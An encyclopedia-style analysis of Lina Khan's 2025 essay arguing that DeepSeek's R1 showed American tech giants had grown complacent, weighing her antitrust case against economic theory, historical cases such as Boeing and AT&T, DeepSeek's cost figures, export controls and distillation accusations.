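# Lina Khan on DeepSeek and the American Tech Giants

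## Lina Khan, DeepSeek and the policy dispute of early 2025

On 4 February 2025 the New York Times published *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants*, a guest essay by Lina Khan, who had chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden. Khan (2025) saw the sudden success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as a warning that American technology companies grow weak when they face too little competition at home, and that this weakness threatens the country's power abroad. She wanted the government to keep enforcing antitrust law against the largest of them and to refuse the special protection she expected them to seek.

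Antitrust law prohibits monopolising a market, agreeing with rivals not to compete, and mergers that reduce competition. The FTC and the Justice Department both enforce it, and the FTC also enforces consumer protection law. Congress created the FTC in 1914 to prevent "unfair methods of competition", as Khan (2025) recalled in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, delivered in January 2025 at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The FTC Act forbids such methods even when they break no other antitrust law.

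Before joining the FTC, Khan had been a business reporter, counsel to the House antitrust subcommittee and a professor at Columbia Law School. According to the FTC, she was chair from 15 June 2021 to 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, and left the commission on 31 January. The essay appeared four days later, and she wrote in it "as an antitrust enforcer", although she no longer was one. She still had the FTC's pending monopolisation suits against Facebook and Amazon to defend. Both were on their way to trial by her account at Brookings, and she closed the essay by urging Washington not to reverse course on the suits against the technology giants.

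### R1 and the market fall

DeepSeek was an unusual company to have shaken a stock market. It developed alongside a quantitative hedge fund, which trades by algorithm, and the fund financed it. In ChinaTalk's interview *DeepSeek*, Kevin Xu, a technology investor who once worked at the software-hosting company GitHub, described it as closer to a university laboratory than to a business, because it had its own data centre and no pressure to earn revenue. His interviewer put the staff at about 150 engineers. Xu thought the company so untypical, of China or anywhere else, that most people should hesitate to generalise from it.

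DeepSeek released a base model, V3, the day after Christmas 2024, which Xu thought the worst possible date for publicity. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek (2025) reported that R1 matched o1, then OpenAI's reasoning model, on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks. The company charged $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of R1's output.

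DeepSeek also released R1 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights for free and run it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds. With a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, customers send their requests to the developer's service and pay whatever the developer charges. A start-up that has the weights can run the model on its own or rented machines, adapt it, and keep using it regardless of what the original developer later decides. DeepSeek chose the MIT License, which permits nearly any use, including commercial use.

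The licence also allowed distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A strong model answers a large number of questions, and a second model learns to produce similar answers, gaining part of the first one's ability for much less than it cost to develop. DeepSeek published six smaller models that it had distilled from R1 and invited others to do the same. A separate dispute soon arose over whether DeepSeek had itself distilled OpenAI's models.

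Investors took a week to react. By then DeepSeek's free app had passed ChatGPT on Apple's App Store. On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 17%. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*, reported the size of the loss, and NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* called it the largest one-day loss for any US company. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell about 3%. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported losses well beyond chipmakers. That afternoon Oracle was down roughly 15%, and the power company Vistra, which investors had bought because they expected data centres to need ever more electricity, was down more than a quarter.

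Hetzner (2025), in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*, described two beliefs behind those share prices. The first was that only a handful of companies had the money and machines to build the best models. The second was that those companies would profit by keeping their models closed and charging for access. A free model with a reported training cost of under $6 million was evidence against both beliefs, though what that figure covered was open to dispute.

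The fall in shares supports Khan's argument less than it appears to, because Nvidia sells chips, while the companies she names as having stopped inventing are Google, Apple and Amazon. Cheaper training is partly good news for a company that buys chips in bulk. Investors can also change their minds. A year later, Siegler called the episode "more of a hiccup" in *DeepSought*, though still something of a wake-up call.

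Khan took up a post by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. On 26 January, the day before the crash, he called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the satellite with which the Soviet Union beat the United States into orbit in 1957. Khan presumed that he wanted Washington to "flood private industry with capital" rather than create another NASA. This was her inference, as the post was a single sentence and contained no request. A few days later, in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, written for Andreessen's firm, Rampell (2025) did dwell on the expensive federal crash programme that followed Sputnik and the decades of American scientific dominance after it. Sputnik was a foreign threat that the country answered with a national effort. Khan instead used the image of the canary in the coal mine, whose collapse warns miners that the air in their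 own mine has gone bad.

### What the companies were asking for

According to Khan, the dominant technology firms had argued for years that the government must protect them from competition for America to stay ahead. She named no company or document. Her claim is easier to judge when compared with what one leading AI developer had just written.

OpenAI published *AI in America* (2025) on 13 January, a week before R1. OpenAI wanted federal rules in place of what it called a patchwork of state ones. It proposed that developers volunteer to work with national security agencies on testing their models, and that federal law exempt them in return from state regulation of the same risks. It asked Washington to make it easier to supply its most advanced models to allies and to keep them from adversaries. It also warned that $175 billion waiting in global funds would flow to Chinese-backed projects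 if the United States failed to attract it. GZERO Media (2025) reported that OpenAI also asked for national investment in data centres, chip factories and power plants.

The dispute also covered export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Nvidia could ship only weakened versions of its products there. Two days after the market fall, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek made these controls more important than ever, as NBC DFW reported. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day, argued nearly the opposite, that Chinese engineers were learning to do more with fewer chips because chips were scarce. Khan counted the controls among the advantages that American companies had enjoyed and, in her view, squandered, but she did not call for removing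 them.

Some of this fits her description. She warned that executives might ask the government to reduce required testing of models before release, and a voluntary scheme that displaces state rules is at least similar. She also predicted that the industry would renew its requests within weeks or months, and in March OpenAI sent the government new proposals that built on the January ones and again included voluntary partnership.

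The rest fits less well, because OpenAI did not present these requests as shelter from competition and listed "free and fair competition" among its principles. OpenAI is also not one of the giants in Khan's account. She counts companies like it among the outsiders who saw uses for Google's research that Google missed. The plea she had in mind concerns mergers. A second Brookings commentary, sympathetic to her, describes it as a typical Silicon Valley argument that big companies should be allowed to buy their smaller rivals because their resources will keep the country ahead in the AI race. That is a critic's paraphrase, and Khan's essay would have been stronger if it had quoted an executive making the case.

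### The argument before DeepSeek

None of Khan's reasoning was new in February 2025. Drop Site News, an independent news outlet, had pointed this out while shares were still falling, in a commentary headlined *DeepSeek just proved Lina Khan right*.

Khan gave the earlier version of her argument on 13 March 2024, ten months before R1, at a Washington event recorded in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *The Future of American Innovation* (2024). She criticised the idea of the national champion, a company that a government favours or protects because it expects the company to serve the country's interests abroad. Some supporters of the idea conclude that such companies should face lighter antitrust enforcement. *FTC Chair Khan*, an account of the event by the law firm Mintz, gives the main steps of her reply.

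Khan first argued that an economy that relies on one supplier breaks down when that supplier fails, and she mentioned shortages of baby formula and intravenous fluid bags. She then said that monopolies may deliver marginal improvements, but that the discoveries that change an industry have historically come from "the disruptive outsider". She cited the computer and telephone industries during the Cold War, when the United States sued IBM and AT&T, and credited those suits with waves of innovation that included the personal computer. Japan and Europe protected their national champions, which fell behind and which, she said, nobody now remembers.

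Khan applied this to AI at the same event. The FTC was then examining the AI stack, the supply chain from chips through cloud computing and models to applications. She left open whether antitrust law would be enough to check power in those layers, or whether the government would need the heavier tools traditionally used on infrastructure. She did not want to wait, because officials in the early 2000s had assumed that digital markets moved so fast that any monopoly would correct itself, and she regarded the social media companies as the result.

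The 2025 essay follows the speech closely, in places almost word for word. It again cites IBM and AT&T, along with Microsoft, as companies whose prosecution made room for others. Its counter-example is Boeing, a favoured company that absorbed its last American rival in 1997 and, in Khan's account, suffered as a result.

In March 2024 Khan had only history to argue from, and anyone unpersuaded by the history of IBM had no other reason to accept her argument. By February 2025 she could also point to DeepSeek, a foreign rival that was apparently cheap and nearly level with the best American models. She had made the argument first, which counts in her favour, but her forecast was loose. She had said that sheltered companies would fall behind, without saying when, by how much, or whether the AI developers of 2024 were sheltered in the relevant sense. Her February essay also had a new audience,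 an administration two weeks old whose favour, she wrote, technology executives were eager to win.

### The FTC and open-weight models

Khan had a second reason to take an interest in R1. In the essay, she recalled arguing at the FTC that AI developers should release enough information about their models to let smaller companies build on them without depending on a dominant firm's prices or terms of access.

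She had made that case most fully on 25 July 2024 in San Francisco, at Y Combinator, which trains and funds start-ups. In *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan (2024) said the FTC used the term "open-weights models", meaning models whose weights are publicly available, instead of "open-source models", because the software term does not carry over neatly to AI. Her economic argument started from the cost of building a foundation model, the large general model on which others build products, which takes scarce engineers, expensive computing and a great deal of data. The biggest companies already have these inputs, and whoever controls them can shut others out. If the weights are free, a start-up can skip that stage and spend its capital on a product. It also need not fear that a model's owner will later raise the price of access.

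She added three cautions. A company may be open at first, attract developers, and then restrict access once they depend on it; the FTC accused Facebook of doing this to outside app makers. Licence terms can forbid the competition that open weights seem to allow. Criminals can also use open models, for instance to clone voices for fraud. The first caution applies to DeepSeek as much as to any American company, and Xu called it an open question whether DeepSeek could keep publishing its models indefinitely.

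FTC technologists published a blog post that summer, "On Open-Weights Foundation Models", that struck much the same balance. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank wary of new AI regulation, praised it at an FTC public meeting. The post credited open weights with more innovation, competition and consumer choice and with lower costs, as Jung quoted it, and warned that lower barriers also help spammers and scammers. Jung thought the agency was wise to celebrate such models and to use its existing powers against people who misuse them.

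The FTC blog index still listed the post in July 2025. In October, Wired reported that the agency, now under Trump's appointees, had taken down at least three AI posts from Khan's time over the preceding months. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* identifies the open-weights post as one of them. Another was "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm". The agency gave no explanation, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*.

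Open weights have since found support among the already dominant companies. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) published a letter calling open-weight models an important part of the foundation for American leadership in AI, citing wider access and more competition among the reasons.

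## The essay's case that protected companies stop innovating

According to Khan's essay, Google, Apple and Amazon helped transform the American economy in the 2000s, then held their position mainly by buying rivals and building "anticompetitive moats" to keep others out. Khan argues that such companies have little reason to develop technology that would displace their own products, and that "red tape and bureaucratic inertia" also slow very large companies. Breakthroughs therefore have to come from outsiders, and if the dominant companies have bought or excluded the outsiders at home, foreign ones will get there first. She concludes that a government trying to strengthen the country by shielding these companies will weaken it instead.

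Most of her recommendations follow from this argument. She wanted the Trump administration to continue the monopolisation suits, some of which dated from Trump's own first term, and to scrutinise any dominant firm's purchase of an upstart. She also called for AI developers to disclose more about their models, which would help small companies enter the market. Her warning against weaker testing of models before release is harder to reconcile with the argument, because testing rules don't help rivals enter and may well cost a start-up proportionately more than they cost Google.

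### What a monopolist gains from an invention

The claim that dominant companies avoid displacing themselves is based on profit and has a long history in economics. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor in a competitive industry. In a hypothetical example, a monopolist earns 100 from its present product and would earn 150 from a replacement. Inventing the replacement gains the monopolist only 50, because it loses the 100 it already earns. An outsider who starts with nothing and takes the whole market gains 150. If the research costs 80, only the outsider will do it. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

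The monopolist's disadvantage can never exceed the 100 it already earns, so it matters less as the invention gets bigger. If the replacement would earn 1,000, the monopolist gains 900 and the outsider 1,000, and both will probably go ahead. Arrow proved this in general, and his result fits poorly with Khan's view that monopolies make periodic advances but miss breakthroughs. Arrow also assumed that only the monopolist could invent anything for its market. He regarded a company with a temporary lead, which newcomers could challenge with their own inventions, as closer to competition than to monopoly. To apply his result to Google or Amazon, Khan has to show that newcomers cannot enter their markets.

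In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analyzed what happens when a monopolist and an outsider can compete to patent a new product. Gilbert explains the reasoning in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006). Suppose the same monopolist faces a new product that leaves the old one usable, so an outsider who invents it has to share the market. Competition then leaves each firm with 40, so the outsider gains 40 by inventing. The monopolist ends up with 150 if it invents first and 40 if it doesn't, so it gains 110 and will outspend the outsider to win the patent.

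This result is also fragile, because it assumes that whoever spends most is certain to win and that the patent blocks every other way into the market. Gilbert reports that when Jennifer Reinganum modeled discovery as a matter of chance, the challenger spent more than the incumbent on any invention that made the old product obsolete. For lesser inventions, Gilbert could still construct plausible examples in which the incumbent spent more than twice as much as the challenger. Salant (1982) objected in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that if the winner can sell the patent, entrants who are better at research always win the race.

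Even if Gilbert and Newbery are right about the incumbent, their argument doesn't support protecting it. The monopolist gains 110 only because an outsider is threatening to enter. If the government removes the threat, the gain falls to 50. The same numbers explain why a dominant company buys start-ups. A start-up that already has the invention is worth 40 on its own, and its independence costs the incumbent 110, so both owners gain from a sale at any price in between. Their customers lose the price competition they would have had.

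Joseph Schumpeter, the usual authority for the opposing view, wrote in 1942 that economic progress could be traced to large companies. He thought they were better able to pay for research, and that temporary market power was the reward that made research worth doing. Jamison (2025), in *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy*, similarly argued that Khan "is wrong that large companies don't innovate", since academic research finds that both large and small companies create new things. But Khan had said only that monopolies rarely produce the breakthroughs. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, thinks Arrow and Schumpeter are compatible. A company innovates when a better product will win it profitable sales and it can keep part of the benefit. The first condition fails if its customers cannot leave, and the second fails if rivals copy everything at once.

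Khan's other mechanism, bureaucracy, has less theory behind it. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) describes a "folk wisdom" among economists that competition makes firms more efficient, partly because managers fear bankruptcy. It quotes John Hicks's remark that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". On this view, firms become slow because they are safe from competition. But bureaucracy may come from size instead, in which case a huge company with fierce rivals will also have plenty of it.

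On balance, the empirical research supports Khan's view. Gilbert found modest support for the view that large firms gain more from cheaper production methods, because the saving applies to everything they make. He found little evidence that monopoly encourages new products and some that competition does. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a 2005 study of British industries, which Griffith co-wrote, in which patenting rose with competition until profit margins had shrunk to about 5%, and then fell. On that pattern, companies with much higher margins would patent more if they faced more competition. But a later study of American data found that more competition went with less innovation, and a study of prosecuted US cartels found more innovation while the cartels were running than after they were broken up. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the relationship is on average "more positive than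 negative". Shapiro thinks the evidence strongly favours competition. However, this research compares firms and industries, and Khan's further claim that sluggish companies weaken the country rests on her historical cases.

### Boeing

Khan wrote that Boeing's standing as a national champion "likely helped" it win approval to buy McDonnell Douglas, its last American rival in large airliners. The four FTC commissioners who allowed the merger on 1 July 1997 denied this in their statement. They said they had no power to approve a harmful merger on the grounds that it might help American trade, and they called the national champion argument "almost certainly a delusion". They added, consistent with Khan's argument, that the best way to increase exports was to make American firms compete hard at home and abroad.

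The FTC allowed Boeing to buy McDonnell Douglas because most commissioners thought McDonnell Douglas no longer put competitive pressure on other makers of commercial aircraft. It had invested too little for decades, and almost all of the forty airlines that FTC staff interviewed said the same about its competitiveness. Commissioner Azcuenaga disagreed, and in a separate statement she called the airliner side of the deal "a classic case for challenge". Boeing was buying one of only two other manufacturers in the world, and McDonnell Douglas was still bidding for orders. It won 4% of new orders in 1996 and had a backlog worth $7 billion.

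The majority's denial does not prove that Boeing's prestige had no influence, and Khan did write "likely". But her only evidence is a former Clinton adviser's description of Boeing as a "de facto national champion", and the detailed official explanation gives a different reason.

In *Earth to Lina Khan*, a reply to the essay, Siegler grants that Boeing might be fine today if it hadn't merged with McDonnell Douglas, but he suspects the story is more complicated and involves McDonnell Douglas's own troubles and competition from Airbus. Airbus is a problem for Khan's argument because Boeing got into trouble despite having a strong foreign rival throughout. Her essay also blames the merger for damaging Boeing's culture, but a bad merger could do that even if the companies had many competitors. The evidence closest to her theory is a remark by Scott Kirby, chief executive of United Airlines, that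 the merger had allowed Boeing to slow down innovation and reduce quality. Khan quoted it in her 2024 speech, as Michele Hujber reported. *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, endorsed the Boeing comparison the day after the essay appeared but added no evidence.

### AT&T, IBM and Microsoft

AT&T is Khan's best example because the government acted against it twice and economists have measured what followed each time. Its Bell System provided more than 85% of American local telephone service in the 1970s and made most of the country's telephone equipment.

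A 1956 settlement forced Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) estimated that this increased later inventions building on those patents by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies. They compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents belonging to other companies, according to the journal version of the paper. AcaWiki, a site that summarises academic papers, reports that they counted later patents citing the originals over five years and that the increase occurred outside telecommunications.

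The Bell case is the closest thing to a test of Khan's disclosure proposal, since small companies used a dominant firm's knowledge once they had access to it. But Bell gave up patents on things it had already invented. A standing duty to disclose would also apply to future inventions, and a company that expects to share them has less reason to pay for the research.

The second intervention was the breakup. The Justice Department sued in 1974, alleging that Bell used its control of local lines to shut out rival long-distance carriers and equipment makers, and in 1984 the local companies became independent. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patenting by American inventors in technologies where Bell had been active with patenting in similar technologies where it had not. After the breakup, patenting in Bell's fields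 rose by 19% relative to the others (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. Research spending in the industry also rose, so companies were not just filing more patents for the same amount of research.

Jamison warned that breaking up today's companies "chokes their AI engines", and people had the same fear for Bell Laboratories, perhaps the most productive industrial laboratory in history. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, but its output of top inventions did not fall. Other companies more than made up the difference. The two economists also found a similar rise of about 15% in oil-related patents after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911.

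These results support Khan's case, but Bell Laboratories is a bad example for her claim that breakthroughs come from outsiders. The transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system came out of a protected monopoly. In the 1956 case, outsiders contributed by finding further uses for Bell's inventions.

We can also learn little about IBM and Microsoft from the Bell findings. Watzinger and Schnitzer count the Bell breakup as the only one in a century that the government imposed on a monopolist under the main American law against monopolisation. IBM and Microsoft were not broken up, so if the suits against them made room for other companies, they did so in another way, such as by making executives more cautious. Khan does not explain in her essay how the suits would have done this.

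Siegler denies that it happened in Microsoft's case. He thinks the lawsuit distracted the company a little at best. In his view, the internet was always going to disrupt Windows, and Microsoft's real failure was that it neither foresaw nor created Google. He is probably right that no court could have produced Google. But a distracted Microsoft is roughly what a defender of the lawsuit would hope for, and the internet did not remove Microsoft's power to obstruct rivals. A dominant company can make rivals' products work badly with its own, which Griffith and Van Reenen say was central to the European Commission's 2004 case against Microsoft. Siegler and Khan are both guessing what would have happened if nobody had sued.

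### Google and the Transformer

Khan's most recent example is the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Google researchers developed it in 2017. She says Google made little use of it until some of those researchers left to join or start other firms, which showed what it could do. Brookings makes the related point that the breakthroughs of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek came from start-ups and owed nothing to national champions.

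Her critics accept the facts. Jamison agrees that Google's parent company, Alphabet, failed to exploit the design. Siegler replies that this is the market working, because Google had the technology but could not see its value and other people could, just as Microsoft could not see Google coming.

This is a strong objection, because no lawsuit was needed for Google's researchers to leave. Arrow himself listed the movement of staff between firms among the ways that knowledge spreads. The example fits Khan's theory only if Google held back to protect the profits of its existing business. If Google failed to notice what it had, the replacement effect doesn't explain its behavior, and the essay offers no evidence about its motives. The newcomers were also less independent than Khan suggests, since Microsoft became OpenAI's partner and Amazon became Anthropic's.

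Still, Siegler's reply supports part of Khan's policy. The market worked because researchers could leave, raise money and sell a rival product. If Google had been able to buy each new company, the same design might have gone unused.

### Acquisitions and start-ups

Siegler's sharpest complaint is that Khan's merger policy hurt the start-ups it was meant to help. Investors back young companies hoping to sell them. He argues that by "effectively blocking" every acquisition, she removed the most likely way to do that, so fewer people founded companies and more stayed in safe jobs at the technology giants. He exaggerates the blocking, since he mentions a deal she failed to stop, Meta's purchase of a virtual-reality fitness company. But he is right about what founders expect. Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2024) cite a 2020 survey in which 58% of American entrepreneurs thought their likely exit was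 a sale to an established company.

The harm from a strict policy depends on which deals it stops. Eisfeld (2025), in *Entry and Acquisitions in Software Markets*, modeled business software markets in which the hope of a buyout encourages people to start companies. In the model, banning all start-up acquisitions reduced entry by about 16% in the average market, while blocking only high-priced purchases by incumbents slightly increased it. Siegler's argument therefore holds against a general ban, but Khan asks for scrutiny of purchases by dominant firms.

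Buyouts by the giants may discourage founders. In *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*, Koski, Kässi and Braesemann tracked 742 product markets from 2003 to 2021. They found that after Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook or IBM bought a company in one of these markets, fewer new companies entered it and venture capital funding fell, in both the United States and Europe. One explanation is that customers who expect a giant to absorb a new product see little point in switching to it early, which makes the start-up a worse investment. Another possibility, which Koski and colleagues acknowledge, is that investors think the best target has gone and look elsewhere. They also cite research that found venture funding rose for a few quarters after such deals.

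The purchased companies don't seem to innovate well either. Using data from 60 countries, Berger, Calligaris and colleagues (2025) found in *Acquisitions and their effect on start-up innovation* that start-ups patent less after an acquisition, with no matching rise at the buyer. A buyer may want the staff or the product more than new patents, though.

Segal and Whinston point out in *Antitrust in Innovative Industries* that restraining incumbents raises the profits of new entrants but lowers those of established firms. Since every entrant hopes to become established, a rule that makes entry easier also reduces the profits they can expect if they succeed.

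Merger control can also miss important deals. In AI, large companies have hired a start-up's key people and licensed its technology, leaving the shell of the company behind. Siegler calls these deals "hackquisitions" and thinks there may be a compelling argument that the government should have stopped them.

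## The dispute over what DeepSeek showed

Khan's canary metaphor depends on her inference that American technology markets have too little competition, which she drew from a Chinese company coming close to the best American models at low cost. The examples of Boeing and AT&T may make her conclusion more plausible, but a low-cost foreign rival could have appeared for several other reasons. Some critics took DeepSeek's appearance as evidence that competition was working.

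### Whether the giants are entrenched

Three critics at conservative or free-market think tanks made much the same objection. Paul Steidler wrote in *Lina Khan's Obsessive, Out-the-Door Tech Bashing Op-Ed*, published by the Lexington Institute the next day, that Khan "contradicts herself" by accusing Big Tech of harming competition in AI while a small, low-budget company is overrunning those same firms. City Journal, which the Manhattan Institute publishes, argued that DeepSeek could not have succeeded if the giants were as "dominant and unassailable" as Khan suggested. Jamison, of the American Enterprise Institute, applied the objection to the pending lawsuits, which he said assume that rivals cannot afford the resources to compete in search, online retail, social media and advertising. He wrote that DeepSeek's rise "proves otherwise".

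Jamison's extension is weak. DeepSeek found a cheaper way to train a model, but a new rival to Facebook would struggle because its users' friends aren't on it, not because software is expensive to write. The objection is much stronger when limited to AI. Khan had argued in 2024 that the biggest companies could use their control of computing, data and engineers to shut others out, and DeepSeek seemed to have managed with far less computing than they had.

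Her best reply is that DeepSeek came from outside the market she was describing. A dominant American company can deal with a domestic challenger by buying it, hiring away its staff or controlling the computing it rents. None of this works well against a company in Hangzhou that has its own chips and a hedge fund's money. DeepSeek's success therefore does not show that American startups can easily challenge the dominant companies, just as Toyota's success in the United States in the 1970s did not show that it was easy to start a car company in Detroit.

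Khan does not make this reply in the essay, although her argument depends on it. Drop Site News came closest, writing that the moat protecting American companies from domestic competition had "created the conditions that allowed them to atrophy". It published this eight days before her essay, so it was not answering her critics.

The reply also gives Khan's argument less support than it needs. DeepSeek did enter the American market. Its app led Apple's chart within a week and anyone could download the model, so customers were free to switch. A foreign challenger does not show that the market is closed, even if it also fails to show that the market is open. To show that it is closed, Khan would need an American DeepSeek that the giants had bought or starved of resources. Siegler, a technology writer who used to invest for Google's venture capital arm, asked what was stopping an American company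 from doing the same thing cheaply and answered that nothing was, but neither he nor Khan gave an example.

### What the training figures include

Khan wrote cautiously about costs, saying it was "unclear precisely how much more efficient" DeepSeek's models were and that the American tech giants had "seemingly" been "challenged on the cheap".

The famous figure of under $6 million comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and is the cost of training V3, the base model from which DeepSeek made R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. Nearly all of those hours went to pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes its earlier research and its trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. Because the figure covers only chip time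 at the assumed rental price, it also excludes salaries and what DeepSeek paid to buy chips.

Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, which DeepSeek disclosed in September 2025 when Nature published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* compares the combined cost with the "tens of millions of dollars" that rival models are thought to have cost.

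The chip time DeepSeek reported for V3 is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates, from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, that V3 should have needed about 2.5 million chip hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. On that estimate, V3 followed the usual relationship between computing and model size.

DeepSeek's total spending was much larger than the $6 million attributed to its final training run. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Has Spent Over $500 Million on Nvidia Chips* relays a Financial Times report of that estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. People often compare the $6 million with a figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said in 2023 that training foundation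 models had cost "much more" than $100 million, CTV News reported. The comparison is unreliable unless Altman was also counting only the final run.

A company that owns half a billion dollars' worth of chips is not quite the hungry start-up that Khan's theory describes. That figure is also a problem for Jamison's argument. He thought DeepSeek had removed a barrier to newcomers, but the barrier remains if a newcomer needs that much equipment before it can train a model for $6 million.

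### Scarce chips

Siegler thought American export controls had forced DeepSeek to be efficient. Jamison gave a more general version, that innovators find alternatives when they run short of something critical. If they are right, DeepSeek learned to economise because it had to, and American companies didn't because they could buy as many chips as they could afford. That could explain the difference without monopoly. Khan would also be wrong to count the controls among the American companies' advantages.

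The known facts fit this explanation fairly well. DeepSeek trained both models mainly on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, and used 512 of them for R1. The US government banned sales of the H800 to China in 2023, and Nvidia confirmed it had delivered DeepSeek's chips before the ban, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek later acknowledged using another restricted chip, the A100, to prepare a smaller prototype.

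Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, said his "understanding" was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, a better chip that the export controls covered, and could not admit it. He gave no evidence in that report. If he was right, chips were less scarce than DeepSeek's admirers thought, which would weaken both the scarcity explanation and Khan's claim that the challenge was cheap.

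Khan could answer that companies under real competitive pressure cut their costs whether or not chips are scarce. That is true where customers care mainly about price, but in early 2025 the American developers were competing mainly to have the best model, and a company doing that may sensibly spend any savings on a bigger model. So DeepSeek's cost-cutting is weak evidence about American competition, even if chip scarcity was only part of the cause.

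### Distillation

If DeepSeek trained R1 on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation, it saved money partly by using work that American companies had already paid for. R1 would then be poor evidence that those companies had stopped inventing. Siegler cited suggestions by Microsoft and OpenAI that DeepSeek had done this, and added that it undercut Khan's call for developers to disclose more, because DeepSeek would have learned from a closed model. Jamison worried that distillation lets competitors "piggyback" on other companies' work, which is a reason for developers to disclose less.

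DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They said it had learned by trial and error, attempting problems and receiving a reward for correct answers. They conceded that V3 had learned from web pages, some of which contain text written by other companies' models. DeepSeek did not publish its training data. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the denial "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the paper and works at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, could not be certain, but said other laboratories' attempts to repeat the method suggested it worked well enough without copying.

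American accusations grew in February 2026, when Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. DeepSeek accounted for a little over 150,000 of these exchanges, or about 1%, according to *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*.

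In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made the accusation about R1 itself. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses DeepSeek of distilling American models since at least late 2024 to produce training data for R1 and V3. It calls the $5.6 million figure misleading because that figure omits the true cost of the data.

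The agencies' list of sources does not settle whether DeepSeek used distillation for the R1 that shook the market in January 2025, because it includes GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months later. The agencies may have had later updates of R1 and V3 in mind. The charge could still be true of the original R1, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time. Even if it is true, it does not show how much difference distillation made. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured its role in China's wider AI sector.

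DeepSeek probably used American models to some extent, and more as time went on, but there is good evidence that its method for R1 could work without them. Even if the agencies are right, part of Khan's argument still holds. Anthropic and the agencies both describe distillation as a breach of the American companies' terms of use. An American start-up that did the same would face a lawsuit at home, so distillation may be another option open to foreign challengers but not to domestic ones.

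### Rivalry and scale in American AI

Siegler's most damaging point is that the American AI market was, if anything, "too competitive", with the giants spending so much that they risked annoying Wall Street. If so, Khan's premise is false for the AI industry. Even Drop Site, which called the industry an oligopoly, described a war between OpenAI and Microsoft, Google, and Meta.

Khan is also inconsistent about which companies DeepSeek challenged. She wrote that it had challenged "America's tech giants", but the model that R1 matched was OpenAI's o1. Elsewhere in the essay, when she discusses the success of companies like OpenAI, she counts them among the "independent firms".

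Khan could reply that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on the giants for money and computing, though she did not make this argument in the essay. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and within a month Google had made a similar deal with Anthropic, according to ITIF's *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?*. The market has fewer real rivals than it appears to if these investments let the giants influence what the newer companies build and whom they compete with. But if the giants only supply money and machines, the investments have strengthened competition. Khan told Krugman in 2026 that the terms of such deals had been murky when the FTC was examining them.

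The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published its article three days after Khan's. It did not name her essay, but it was answering the antitrust movement she belongs to. ITIF argued that large companies help the United States compete with China. Google's researchers invented the Transformer, Amazon's cloud business gave start-ups access to computing they could not have built, and China encourages its own companies to merge to win markets abroad. If ITIF is right, Khan's remedy could do harm even where her diagnosis is correct, because a smaller Google would have less to spend on research.

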